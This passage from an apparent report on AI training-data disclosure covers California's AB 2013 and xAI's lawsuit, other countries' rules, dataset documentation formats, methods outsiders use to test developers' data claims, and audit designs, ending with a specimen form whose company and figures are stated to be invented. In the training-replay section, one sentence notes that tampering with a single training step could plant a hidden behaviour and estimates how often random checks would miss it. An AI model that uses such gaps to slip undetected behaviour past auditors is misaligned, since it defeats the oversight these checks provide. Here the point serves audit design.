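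The bill was originally stricter. According to Shen and colleagues, legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", allowed ranges for dataset size, and narrowed the scope from AI in general to generative AI. The California State Assembly's committee analysis lists privacy groups and the Concept Art Association among the early supporters. Industry associations including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* shows that a 2025 law tidying up California's legal codes left the twelve topics unchanged.

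### What developers have posted

OpenAI has released both open-weight and closed models, and it covers all of them in one short page, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. The page lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data as sources. The datasets contain "trillions of tokens of textual, image, audio, and audiovisual content". OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and first used it in 2021. The page touches on most of the twelve topics, but it doesn't name any dataset, model, language or country, or show how the tokens are divided between text and images.

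Google also uses one brief statement for its generative AI services, including Ads, Search and Gemini. Shen and colleagues found it vague too, although Google acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal or consumer information. The researchers rated Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three, with some information on how the company acquires and processes data, but Anthropic's models are closed. xAI, the developer of Grok, has published the weights of some older models. According to Popular AI, its summary lists broad categories such as public internet data and third-party material.

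NVIDIA's model cards give the kind of figures that would make these summaries more useful. For Nemotron 3 Super, a text model, NVIDIA lists 153 datasets totaling 15,573,172,908,990 tokens, collected between 2013 and 24 February 2026. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, also a text model, NVIDIA (2026) reports more than 20 trillion tokens and says collection ended in December 2025. These fields overlap with the size and date topics in California's law, so the cards may partly serve as NVIDIA's documentation under it.

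California may eventually require more than OpenAI and Google have disclosed. AB 2013 contains no penalty, but it would probably be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to a committee analysis cited by Popular AI. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosures. But in January 2026 the Attorney General had issued no guidance on how detailed a summary must be, as Sokhansanj (2026) noted in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

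### xAI's lawsuit

Three days before the law took effect, xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to block it. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025) reports that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that forcing it to reveal trade secrets takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, and that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment. It also argues that terms such as "dataset" and "data point" are too vague.

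Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. California must therefore show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and isn't more extensive than necessary. xAI had questioned whether consumers would benefit from the disclosures, but Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use them. He gave the example of someone checking whether a model had been trained on certain medical data.

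That reasoning would also apply to someone checking for Swahili, although they wouldn't find the answer in the summaries. Bernal thought xAI still had "a distinct possibility" of succeeding later on its First Amendment claim, and that further evidence might show high-level summaries to be of limited use to consumers. The vagueness claim failed at this stage partly because xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. xAI had also asked whether the law covers systems it licenses or builds on, but Bernal declined to decide because xAI hadn't alleged that it had any.

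xAI's trade-secret claim depends on how much detail California demands. Sokhansanj argues that if the Attorney General accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that complying would reveal anything valuable. On the other hand, the law's application to models released before it existed could help xAI, because the company may reasonably have expected to keep that information confidential. California therefore has a legal incentive to accept vague summaries, although vague summaries also make it harder to show that the law helps consumers.

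xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the law, argues that large companies control what the public can find out about how their systems work, and that transparency laws can loosen that control. xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Its ruling will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear it could weaken disclosure laws across the country. Meanwhile, developers still have to publish.

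### Federal pre-emption and pending bills

In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium in the federal budget package that would have pre-empted California's AI laws (Goodwin, 2025), but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department, in the same order, to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and AB 2013 was still in force at the end of November 2026.

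Bills on training data have mostly aimed to help copyright owners. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, would let copyright owners sue a developer that failed to give them a list of their works in its training data, for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is higher. The federal TRAIN Act, which senators reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records if they believe in good faith that it used their work. Either bill could help a photographer find out whether particular pictures were used, but would not help a buyer learn which languages or countries the corpus covers.

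An earlier federal bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have had the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure standards for large models. The information the agency would have considered included the size and composition of the training data, with broad demographic and language information. The bill was introduced in the House in December 2023 and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

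### Duties in China and South Korea

Article 19 of China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* requires providers to explain the source, size and type of their training data, and their labelling rules, when authorities inspect them. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't require providers to publish this information or to report the share of data in each language.

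A Chinese technical standard from 2024, TC260-003, comes closer to addressing cultural sourcing. It calls for several sources of data for each language and, if a provider uses foreign data, a reasonable mix of domestic and foreign material. A developer that follows it has to keep at least a coarse record of where its data came from. Alibaba and DeepSeek may therefore hold information about data origin that their technical reports omit.

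South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Operators of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used in areas such as health care and hiring, must be ready to explain the system's results and give an overview of its training data where technically feasible. The Act doesn't name language or origin as parts of that overview. The duty depends on how a company uses a system, so releasing a general-purpose model's weights wouldn't by itself trigger it.

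### Documentation standards for datasets and models

Researchers proposed most of the voluntary formats to help people judge whether a dataset or model suits their purpose. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, borrows the idea from the sheets that accompany electronic components. A dataset's creators answer questions about why and how they made it, what it contains, how they processed it and who will maintain it. The form mentions geographic coverage only as an example, in a question about whether a sample represents the larger set it came from, and it has no standard question about language. The creators of an image dataset could include a full table of countries, but they could also complete the form without one.

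Data statements cover language much better. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed them for text and speech datasets in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018). The dataset's creator gives a standard language tag, describes the language variety in words, and reports the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of the speakers or writers. A separate part covers the annotators, including their training. The creator also records when and where people produced the language, and whether it was spontaneous or scripted.

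Suppose a company paid students to write Swahili captions for 50,000 photographs. In a data statement, it would use the tag sw-KE, for Swahili as used in Kenya, and explain that the writers were students in Nairobi, most in their twenties and some with Kikuyu as their first language. From these details, the company would learn that the captions might not suit older speakers in coastal towns or in Tanzania. It couldn't learn this from the percentage of the data in Swahili. It would need to add where people took the photographs, because data statements record location only for the language.

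Nobody can collect such details for billions of web pages. The format works best for speech recordings, human-written captions and post-training examples, because the developer usually knows who produced them or can ask. For a web crawl, the developer could describe the language varieties and kinds of website, and mark the writers' demographics as unknown.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their main concern was performance across different groups and conditions, but they included a section on training data. If a developer could not describe the data fully, they asked for at least its distribution over the factors that matter for the model. For a multilingual image model, those would include language and region. None of the main commercial releases compared earlier meets this minimum for language.

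Hugging Face model cards also have machine-readable fields for languages and datasets that people can use to search the site. A language tag doesn't show whether the model supports the language or the language merely appears in its data. For datasets, the industry group MLCommons introduced a more detailed format called Croissant in 2024. Croissant files describe a dataset's contents in a form that search engines and training software can read. They have a recommended field for the languages of the content, and an extension adds a field for annotator demographics. Creators can also state the geographic area the data covers, using the general web vocabulary on which Croissant is based.

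If every dataset in a corpus had a complete Croissant file, a developer could list the corpus's languages automatically. The developer would still have to count the data in each language and apply its own sampling weights to work out each one's share.

### Whether open source AI requires open data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of its *Open Source AI Definition* in October 2024. Under the definition, people must be able to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the code and "data information", which is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This includes a complete description of all training data, covering its origins, characteristics, selection, labelling and filtering. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or sold by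 third parties and state where to get it, but doesn't have to release the data itself.

Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free software projects, argued that the definition eroded the meaning of "open source". They see training data as roughly equivalent to a program's source code, so a developer that keeps it back withholds what people need to study and change the model. People can fine-tune a model with only its weights, but they need the training data to retrain it without a pirated book collection or with more Tamil. The Free Software Foundation took a similar view. It allowed that a developer might have ethical reasons to keep some data private, such as medical records, and that the resulting system could be justified, but it still wouldn't consider that system free.

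The OSI's defence is that some developers can't lawfully or ethically release their data, even if they are willing to explain everything about it. A hospital can't publish patients' scans, and the Māori broadcaster that Mozilla describes couldn't release its recordings under its licence. Copyright law also differs between countries, so sharing a dataset may be lawful in one and unlawful in another. Public datasets can also become unavailable. EleutherAI, a research group, trained its Pythia models on the Pile, a public dataset that its host took down in 2023 after a complaint about Books3. If open source required the data, Pythia could have lost the label without any change to the model.

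These are good reasons for an exception, but they don't justify letting a developer withhold data that it could share. The definition requires a developer to list public data but not to supply a copy, and items on the web disappear, as the Apertus team found with some of its images. It is also hard to test whether a description is detailed enough to build a "substantially equivalent" system, because few outsiders can afford to train a large model.

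Access to the data is clearly better for an auditor interested in languages and origins, because outsiders can count for themselves and check the developer's figures. But access isn't enough. Someone still has to count the languages, and Blankvoort notes that even an open dataset is hard to reproduce or assess for rights if nobody explains how its creators collected it. Complete data information should include the languages as one of the data's "characteristics", but the OSI doesn't mention language shares or countries.

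Mozilla's check of notable releases showed that companies rarely meet even the weaker standard. Commercial developers could therefore disclose far more before the dispute over releasing the data would affect them.

### How the instruments compare

The table includes the EU template and the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) for comparison. "Not specified" means that a developer could include the information under a broader heading but doesn't have to.

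| Instrument | Sources | Language names | Language shares | Geographic origin | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU template | Large public datasets and top scraped domains | Yes | No | Scraped data; otherwise only if readily available | Yes |
| California AB 2013 | Sources or owners, in summary | Not specified | No | Not specified | Yes |
| China's Interim Measures | Yes, to regulators during inspections | Not specified | No | Not specified | Yes |
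| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Overview, for high-impact systems | Not specified | No | Not specified | Yes |
| FMTI, 2025 edition | Yes | Languages with at least 1% of text | Yes, for the same languages | No | No |
| Datasheets | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | As an example of representativeness | No |
| Data statements | Yes | Yes, with the variety | Not specified | Place where people spoke or wrote | No |
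| Model cards, as first proposed | Where possible | If relevant to performance | If relevant to performance | If relevant to performance | No |
| Croissant | Yes | Recommended | No | Optional | No |
| Open Source AI Definition | Yes, for all data | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Only to meet the definition |

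## How to check a developer's data claims from outside

Nearly all of these laws and standards rely on developers to describe their own data accurately. Anyone who downloads a model's weights and tokenizer can test some of those descriptions, because both carry traces of the data the developer used. These traces show most clearly which languages the text was in, and least clearly where the images came from.

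### What the order of a tokenizer's merges reveals

Most developers build their tokenizers by byte-pair encoding. A program splits sample text into bytes, finds the most frequent neighbouring pair and merges it into a single token. It then recounts the pairs and merges again, often more than 100,000 times. Developers release the ordered list of merges with the model because users need it to run the model.

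Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Mixture Inference* that the order in which a tokenizer learned its merges limits what the mix of languages in its training text can have been. Suppose that text was all English or Spanish, and an outsider has counted how often three pairs of tokens occur in samples of each language.

| Pair | Per million in English | Per million in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
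| th | 30 | 1 |
| de | 5 | 35 |
| in | 20 | 12 |

If English makes up a share x of the text, the frequencies in the mixture are:

th: 30x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 29x

de: 5x + 35(1 − x) = 35 − 30x

in: 20x + 12(1 − x) = 12 + 8x

The program merged "th" first, so "th" was at least as frequent as "de". Then 1 + 29x ≥ 35 − 30x, so x ≥ 34/59, or 57.6%. "th" was also at least as frequent as "in", which gives a weaker bound of x ≥ 11/21, or 52.4%. The program merged "de" second, so "de" was at least as frequent as "in". Then 35 − 30x ≥ 12 + 8x, so x ≤ 23/38, or 60.5%. If the first merge left the other counts unchanged, English made up between 57.6% and 60.5% of the text. A developer that claimed an even split would be wrong, because "de" would then have had a frequency of 20 and "th" only 15.5, so the program would have merged "de" before "th".

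A real tokenizer supplies many thousands of such inequalities. Some contradict each other because the outsider's samples differ from the developer's text, so Hayase and colleagues look for the shares that violate them least. They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained themselves. With ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points, compared with 12 points for random guessing. The error rose to about 1.7 points when the tokenizers were trained on web pages but the counts came from Wikipedia. An outsider rarely has text that closely matches the developer's, so the larger error is more realistic. With an error of that size, an outsider could check a claim of 30% Chinese but not a claim of 0.5% Swahili.

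In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) use the merge order differently. Tokens from early merges are generally more common, and they found that frequency falls along the list in much the same way for different languages and subjects. They learn this pattern from public text, use it to estimate how common each token was in the hidden text, and add up the estimates by language. With four languages in equal amounts, the average error was about 3% of each share, compared with 9% for the method of Hayase and colleagues. On SmolLM, whose training data is public, the new method's error was about 6% and the older method's about 9%, but that test compared kinds of source, not languages. Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen team, but they could not test the method on Qwen because its training data isn't public.

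### Tokenizers built on other data

Both methods estimate what text the tokenizer was trained on, which may differ greatly from what the model was trained on. Llama 3 is the clearest example. Hayase and colleagues found that Meta had copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own. They estimated that 48.5% of the text used to learn the new merges was in languages other than English. Yet Meta says only 8% of Llama 3.1's training mix was multilingual. Both figures can be right, because Meta evidently added the merges to handle other languages better.

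OpenAI also reused a tokenizer. *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the open-weight model's training data as mostly English, but the model's tokenizer extends GPT-4o's, which Hayase and colleagues estimated was trained on 39% non-English text. A developer may also train a new tokenizer on a different mixture of data from the model's. *TREX* (2026), for example, describes a way to choose the mixture that lets a tokenizer encode many languages in the fewest tokens.

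Outside researchers can use a tokenizer's merge order to refute claims about the text used to train the tokenizer, but only to question claims about the text used to train the model. The merge order contains no information about training images, because a vision encoder processes images without using these merges.

### Unusual tokens

A long phrase becomes a single token only if it is very common in the text used to train the tokenizer, so reading the longest tokens can expose poor filtering. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts read GPT-4o's Chinese tokens of more than two characters. The experts classified 773 (46.6%) as spam or other unwanted content, mostly from gambling and adult sites. The researchers also trained an AI model to identify such tokens, and it found 48 in Qwen's vocabulary and 17 in DeepSeek's.

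These tokens would contradict a claim that the developer had cleaned the tokenizer's text carefully. They don't show that the model learned from the same pages, because the developer may have filtered its training data later. GPT-4o could repeat only 54% of the unwanted phrases correctly, compared with 96% of ordinary ones, so many of the unwanted phrases probably appeared rarely in its training data.

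The weights also offer some evidence, because they include a vector for each token, and training adjusts these vectors. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* describes using unusually large vectors to pick out suspicious tokens, then asking OpenAI's models to translate them. A correct translation suggests that the phrase was in the model's training data. One reader objected that many things affect a vector's size, so firm conclusions would require controlled experiments.

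### Text that the model writes or predicts

Generating text from a model without a prompt tests the model itself instead of its tokenizer. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) generated 100,000 random passages from each of several open-weight models and identified the language of each passage. For Llama 3.1, 92.3% of the passages were in English, leaving 7.7% in other languages, close to the 8% Meta disclosed. For Qwen 3, 73.4% were in English and 22.8% in Chinese.

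A test of the method compared Llama 2's output with the language table that Meta had published. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.77 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 13-billion one. Two more runs of the larger model gave 0.70 and 0.71. These results are good for the order of the languages, but they don't establish that the individual shares are accurate. The correlation fell to about 0.6 for fine-tuned versions of both models, so the check is less reliable when a developer releases only a fine-tuned version.

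Random output can also help test claims about sources. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) describes a classifier trained to tell apart three public datasets derived from Common Crawl. It was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The paper reports that the same approach, applied to a model's random output, can estimate how much each source contributed to the model if an outsider has samples of every source. An outsider could use it to test whether a developer used FineWeb, but not to identify a private collection.

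Another option is to measure how well the model predicts new text in each language. The loss is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Since tokenizers split text differently, *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) converts loss into bits per byte:

bits per byte = (number of tokens × average loss per token) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

If a tokenizer splits 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens and the model's average loss is 2 nats per token, the result is (250 × 2) / (1,000 × ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per byte. The text should be newer than the model, so the model can't have memorised it. Byte premiums still distort comparisons between languages, so it's fairer to compare several models on one Georgian text, or to compare the total bits for translations of the same passage.

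A model's loss, or prediction error, on text in a given language roughly indicates how much of that language it was trained on. In *Open Llama2 Model for the Lithuanian Language* (2024), predictions improved as the model trained on more of a Lithuanian corpus, but the gains levelled off. After training on a tenth of the corpus, it already predicted Lithuanian better than Llama 3 did. A very high loss on Hindi text would therefore cast serious doubt on a claim of 500 billion Hindi training tokens, but a low loss would be consistent with a wide range of amounts.

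A tester could measure a multimodal model's loss on a Swahili caption with and without its picture. If the picture reduces the loss much less than it does for an English caption, the developer may have used few images with Swahili text.

### Whether a particular work was in the data

Photographers and publishers care more about whether particular works were used than about shares of the training data. Membership inference is a way to test whether a given text was in that data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a widely known method, Min-K% Prob. The tester calculates the probability the model gives to each word, then averages the lowest of these, such as the bottom 20%. Text that wasn't in the training data tends to contain a few words the model gives very low probabilities, so a high average suggests that the text was in the data.

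The paper reports consistently good results, partly on a benchmark of Wikipedia text from before and after the models' training. But older and newer articles also differ in the events they mention and the words they use, so a method could do well by detecting an article's age. Hayase and colleagues cite a later survey in which many attacks did barely better than chance once the developer had removed duplicates from the training data, as most developers do. A page may then appear only once among trillions of training tokens, which leaves little trace in the model. A model can also assign a high probability to predictable text, such as a standard legal notice, even if it wasn't trained on that copy.

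Exact reproduction is much stronger evidence. If a model writes out a long, distinctive passage word for word, the passage was almost certainly in its data, although the developer may have copied it from another site.

A publisher can also prepare a test in advance. It generates 1,000 random phrases, secretly picks one, and prints it on many of its pages. Later, it checks which of the 1,000 phrases gets the highest probability from a new model. If the model wasn't trained on those pages, the printed phrase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The date of the text can't distort this result, because all the phrases come from the same generator. A negative result is only weak evidence that the developer didn't use the pages, since it may have filtered the phrase out as spam.

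### Probing for the origin of images

A tester can show a model photographs from different countries and ask what they contain or where they were taken. This method has some support from Pouget and colleagues, who found that training on worldwide images made encoders better at guessing the country. But Wang and colleagues improved such guesses just by using a larger number of distinct images. A low score on Kenyan photos could mean that the training data contained few of them, many copies of the same ones, or captions that never named the place.

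A model can learn some things about a culture from text alone. To separate these from what it learned from images, the company in Nairobi could ask the model in words what a kanga is, then show it new photos of this East African printed cloth, cropping out the Swahili saying along the border. If the model can explain the word but not recognise the cloth, it probably had few well-labelled pictures of it. The fault may also lie with another company's data. Testing Qwen3-VL this way partly tests the images Google used for SigLIP 2, because Alibaba adapted the model's vision encoder from it.

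A tester can ask an image generator for "a house" several hundred times and have people from different regions judge where the results seem to belong. The results depend not only on the original training data but also on the language of the request and on later training towards pictures that users prefer. To estimate each country's share of the training data from these results, researchers would first have to test the method on models trained with known shares.

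### Which claims outsiders can refute

Evidence from the weights is most useful against precise claims, especially claims that something was absent.

| Claim | Evidence against it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The tokenizer's text was half English and half Spanish | A merge order that fits only 58% to 60% English | Refutes it, if the outsider's samples are similar enough |
| The data contained nothing from this publisher | The model strongly prefers the publisher's secret phrase | Refutes it, unless other sites had copied the phrase |
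| Hindi made up 5% of training tokens | Almost no Hindi in random output, and a high loss on new Hindi text | Raises serious doubt |
| 12% of the images came from India | Poor recognition of new photos from India | Raises some doubt |
| The data covered a breadth of languages | None, because almost any result fits | Cannot be tested |

### Replaying a training run

All of these methods infer the data from the model. In verification, the developer supplies the data and a record of the training, and an auditor checks whether they produce the released weights.

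Even if a developer publishes everything, an auditor can't verify its data claims by retraining the model and comparing weights. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips add in different orders, and the small differences grow over a long training run. An auditor who follows the published recipe exactly will still get different weights and can't tell whether rounding or undisclosed data is the cause.

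Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) of Gensyn solved this problem for a small text model, described in *OPEN-1B*. They wrote software that performs every calculation in the same order on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. A single random seed fixes the order of the documents, however many machines are used. At every step, the software also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, the weights and the other training values. An auditor loads a saved version of the model, repeats a step on one machine and compares the hash with the published one. Nobody could repeat the whole run on one machine, so the team invites many auditors to check different steps.

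The model has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Training took 29.5 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 chips. Donaghy and colleagues say reproducibility made the system about five times slower than optimised ordinary software, excluding hashing. With hashing, it was almost seven times slower, processing 169,400 tokens per second against 1,136,000 for the ordinary software.

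Auditors need to check few training steps to verify language shares, because a false share would normally show up in every step. Most of OPEN-1B's steps contain about 4.7 million tokens. If Hindi made up 5% of a well-mixed corpus, a step of that size would include roughly 236,000 Hindi tokens, and if it made up 0.05%, only about 2,400. Undeclared data is harder to detect when it appears in only some steps. If a developer used it in 1% of the steps, 300 random checks would miss all of them about 5% of the time. If the developer tampered with a single step, which might be enough to plant a hidden behaviour, the same 300 checks would miss it more than 99% of the time.

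Replay also shows what training used, which may differ from what the developer selected. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, the program that packed documents into fixed-length sequences discarded 30% to 44% of the text. With an English-only tokenizer, this cut Tamil's share by 41%, a loss that a table of planned sampling weights would not show.

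OPEN-1B's documentation gives the share of each source, such as 66.7% for the web corpus DCLM-Baseline, but not the share of each language. A researcher can count the languages in the published data and be confident that the count applies to this model. Replay can't show where a web page came from or whether its author consented.

A commercial multimodal model would be far harder to audit in this way. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training OPEN-1B took about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations, while Meta reported about 10,000 times as many for Llama 3.1. The developer would also need reproducible software for resizing images, sampling video frames and processing sound. It would have to keep its own copies of the images, since web links stop working, and log the answers the model generated during post-training. If the developer started from another company's language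 model or encoder, the audit would cover only the developer's additions unless the other company had kept the same records.

### Letting an independent inspector see the data

Most commercial developers couldn't publish all this data because of copyright and privacy, but they could let an independent inspector examine it confidentially and publish only the results. The inspector would work on the developer's computers, draw its own random samples, run its own language classifier and have people check the labels.

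A small random sample is enough to estimate the share of a common language. If 100 of 2,000 randomly chosen documents are in Hindi, Hindi probably makes up between 4% and 6% of the documents. If Swahili made up 0.05%, the same sample would contain about one Swahili document. For rare languages, the inspector would have to run a language classifier on the whole corpus and read a sample to correct for false positives. The inspector could also have people estimate which countries are shown in a sample of images. Nobody can reliably estimate this from the weights.

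The inspector also needs evidence that the developer is showing it the data used in training. If the developer had published a hash of the corpus before training, a more balanced corpus substituted later would not match it. To confirm that training used the original corpus, the inspector could replay randomly chosen training steps on the developer's own hardware. This might cost less than Gensyn's approach, because standard software can already reproduce its results exactly on the same machines with the same settings. The inspector would have to trust those machines or bring its own.

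Confidential access to training data is possible in practice. In the New York Times's copyright suit, OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers search training data on computers that OpenAI controlled. The lawyers were looking for particular articles, but an inspector could count languages under the same arrangement. Few developers offer access voluntarily, as IBM does, and none of the releases that Islam and Zaman audited named an outside party with access to the data. A developer that pays for its own inspection could choose a lenient inspector or show it only some of the data, so buyers would need to know who chose the inspector and which training stages it examined.

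## What a disclosure fit for an audit would contain

An auditor can check a disclosure only if it contains specific figures and someone independent can see the data behind them. Researchers and campaigners have proposed most of what such a disclosure should contain, but they have paid less attention to details that matter for multimodal models, such as the language of text inside images.

### What existing proposals ask for

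The fullest proposal for a public form comes from Open Future, a European think tank, and the Mozilla Foundation. In *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content*, Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) would have developers list every dataset with its share of the total, its languages and, where feasible, its dialects. Developers would also estimate how the data divides by characteristics such as language and region. Warso and colleagues first asked for these estimates without exception, in June 2024. Three months later, after feedback from industry, academics and civil society, they asked for them only "where feasible". This qualifier is reasonable for the origin of images, but developers of multilingual models usually already have language labels for their text.

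The blueprint also calls for a separate list of the largest web domains for each modality. The European Commission replaced this with one list that is "representative" across modalities. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) points out that a provider could then rank all its domains together. In a corpus that is mostly text, the sites that supplied the images might not appear on the list.

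In their index, Wan and colleagues ask developers for more exact numbers, including language shares to two significant figures and the overlap between the training data and every capability test whose results they publish. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Recommendations*, want the AI Office to add more fixed questions, link each modified model to its base model's summary, and host all summaries on one website. They also ask providers to keep old versions available and to state when a field doesn't apply, so that readers don't have to guess what a blank means. Islam and Zaman would also have developers state, for each release, which earlier descriptions still apply, which have changed, and where to find the evidence.

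### Three levels of access

Shen and colleagues match each purpose to the least disclosure that would serve it. A written description is enough to show that a developer used varied sources. A photographer looking for a particular picture needs to be able to search the corpus. Someone judging whether the data represents a population needs a large random sample or the whole corpus.

The standard in the table sorts these kinds of access by who gets them: anyone, an accredited auditor, or a regulator. The published proposals don't include this division or the items marked "addition".

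| Level | Item | Who proposed it | Decision it serves | Work for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Language shares of text, with the labelling method | FMTI; Warso and colleagues | Which base model to choose | Small, if text already has labels |
| Public | Tokens seen and distinct tokens in each language | Addition | How much more data to collect | Small; training software can log it |
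| Public | Languages of captions, text in images, speech and post-training data | Addition; the blueprint asks for languages by dataset | Which tasks to test most | Moderate; needs extra classifiers |
| Public | Region where pictures were taken | Warso and colleagues; "unknown" row is an addition | Which places to test | Moderate; people check a sample |
| Public | Error rate of each kind of label | Addition | Whether to trust a small share | Moderate; people check samples |
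| Public | Datasets, and top domains by modality | Warso and colleagues | Whether to look into a rights claim | Small, but with legal risk |
| Public | Models that generated data | EU template; captioning models are an addition | Whether another model's errors may carry over | Small, if logged |
| Public | What changed and what carries over | Islam and Zaman | Whether old test results still apply | Small |
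| Public | Overlap with test data | FMTI | Whether to trust published scores | Moderate |
| Auditor | Random samples from every modality and stage | Shen and colleagues | Whether the public figures are right | Moderate; staff and secure computers |
| Auditor | Search for a particular work | Shen and colleagues | Whether to seek a licence or sue | Large; needs an index of the corpus |
| Auditor | Exact sampling weight of each source | Addition | Whether training followed the stated mixture | Small |
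| Regulator | All data, training logs and contracts | Shen and colleagues | Whether to order corrections or fine the company | Large; needs years of storage |

Only auditors would see the exact weight given to each data source, because these weights are the part of the training recipe that can most plausibly be called a trade secret.

Published cost figures are lacking, but we can roughly estimate the cost of the checks that people have to do. Suppose a model's data covers 87 languages. Checking 100 documents in each, at a minute per document, takes 145 hours. Judging where each of 2,000 images was taken takes another 200 hours if two people each spend three minutes per image. At $30 an hour, the total is about $10,000, or 0.1% of the roughly $10 million IBM spent on its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model. Running classifiers over the images and speech would cost extra.

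345 hours is almost nine weeks of full-time work for one person, which is trivial for IBM but substantial for a volunteer project. Small developers, but not large companies, should therefore be able to write "not measured" in the fields that need human checks. As under the EU rules, a developer that adapts another company's model would describe only its own additions. Paperwork itself does not seem to be the main obstacle for small developers, since they published the first EU summaries. The Apertus team told Blankvoort and colleagues that the researchers' grading method could help small, open providers complete their summaries.

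Auditors would see private material, such as photographs of people and scanned medical forms. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a way to limit the risk. General auditors see only policies and records, while technical evaluators work in a "clean room" with no outside network connection and no way to export data. The paper's examples are model weights and security logs, but the same room would suit a training corpus. The auditor would take out only counts and error rates. The auditor could also search for a photographer's picture and report whether the search found it.

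Some published statistics also need privacy protection. If a speech collection has twelve speakers from two villages, their ages and dialects could identify them. The developer should merge such small groups, and a community that supplied recordings under licence should decide how much detail the developer publishes.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that how much an auditor needs to see depends on how much certainty the client wants. It lists training data summaries, training documentation and records of computing use as useful forms of access. To confirm the share of training data in a given language, an auditor would also need the training samples themselves, because the summary is the claim being checked.

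Some laws already provide access to training data, and *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) compares what they make available. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act guarantees documentation and makes the model and training data available on request or in some cases. An Idaho statute on pretrial risk-assessment tools covers the model and its training data. Providers of general-purpose models in the EU must give the AI Office information about datasets and training methods on request, but the Act exempts free and open-source models from the duty to keep those records unless they pose systemic risk. An open-weight model can therefore reach millions of users even if its developer hasn't prepared the records a regulator would want.

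### A specimen public form

Suppose an invented company, Marula, releases Marula-VL 2, a model that takes text, images and speech. All the figures here are made up. The model's disclosure form would start with languages.

| Language | Text documents | Text tokens seen | Captions | Images with text | Hours of speech | Post-training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55% | 48% | 82% | 60% | 70% | 71% |
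| Chinese | 18% | 14% | 11% | 27% | 15% | 20% |
| Hindi | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.50% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.40% |
| Swahili | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.40% | 0% |
| 83 others, listed separately | 21.9% | 30% | 5.48% | 8.95% | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| Unknown | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Total | 5 billion | 5 trillion | 600 million | 200 million | 80,000 | 3 million |

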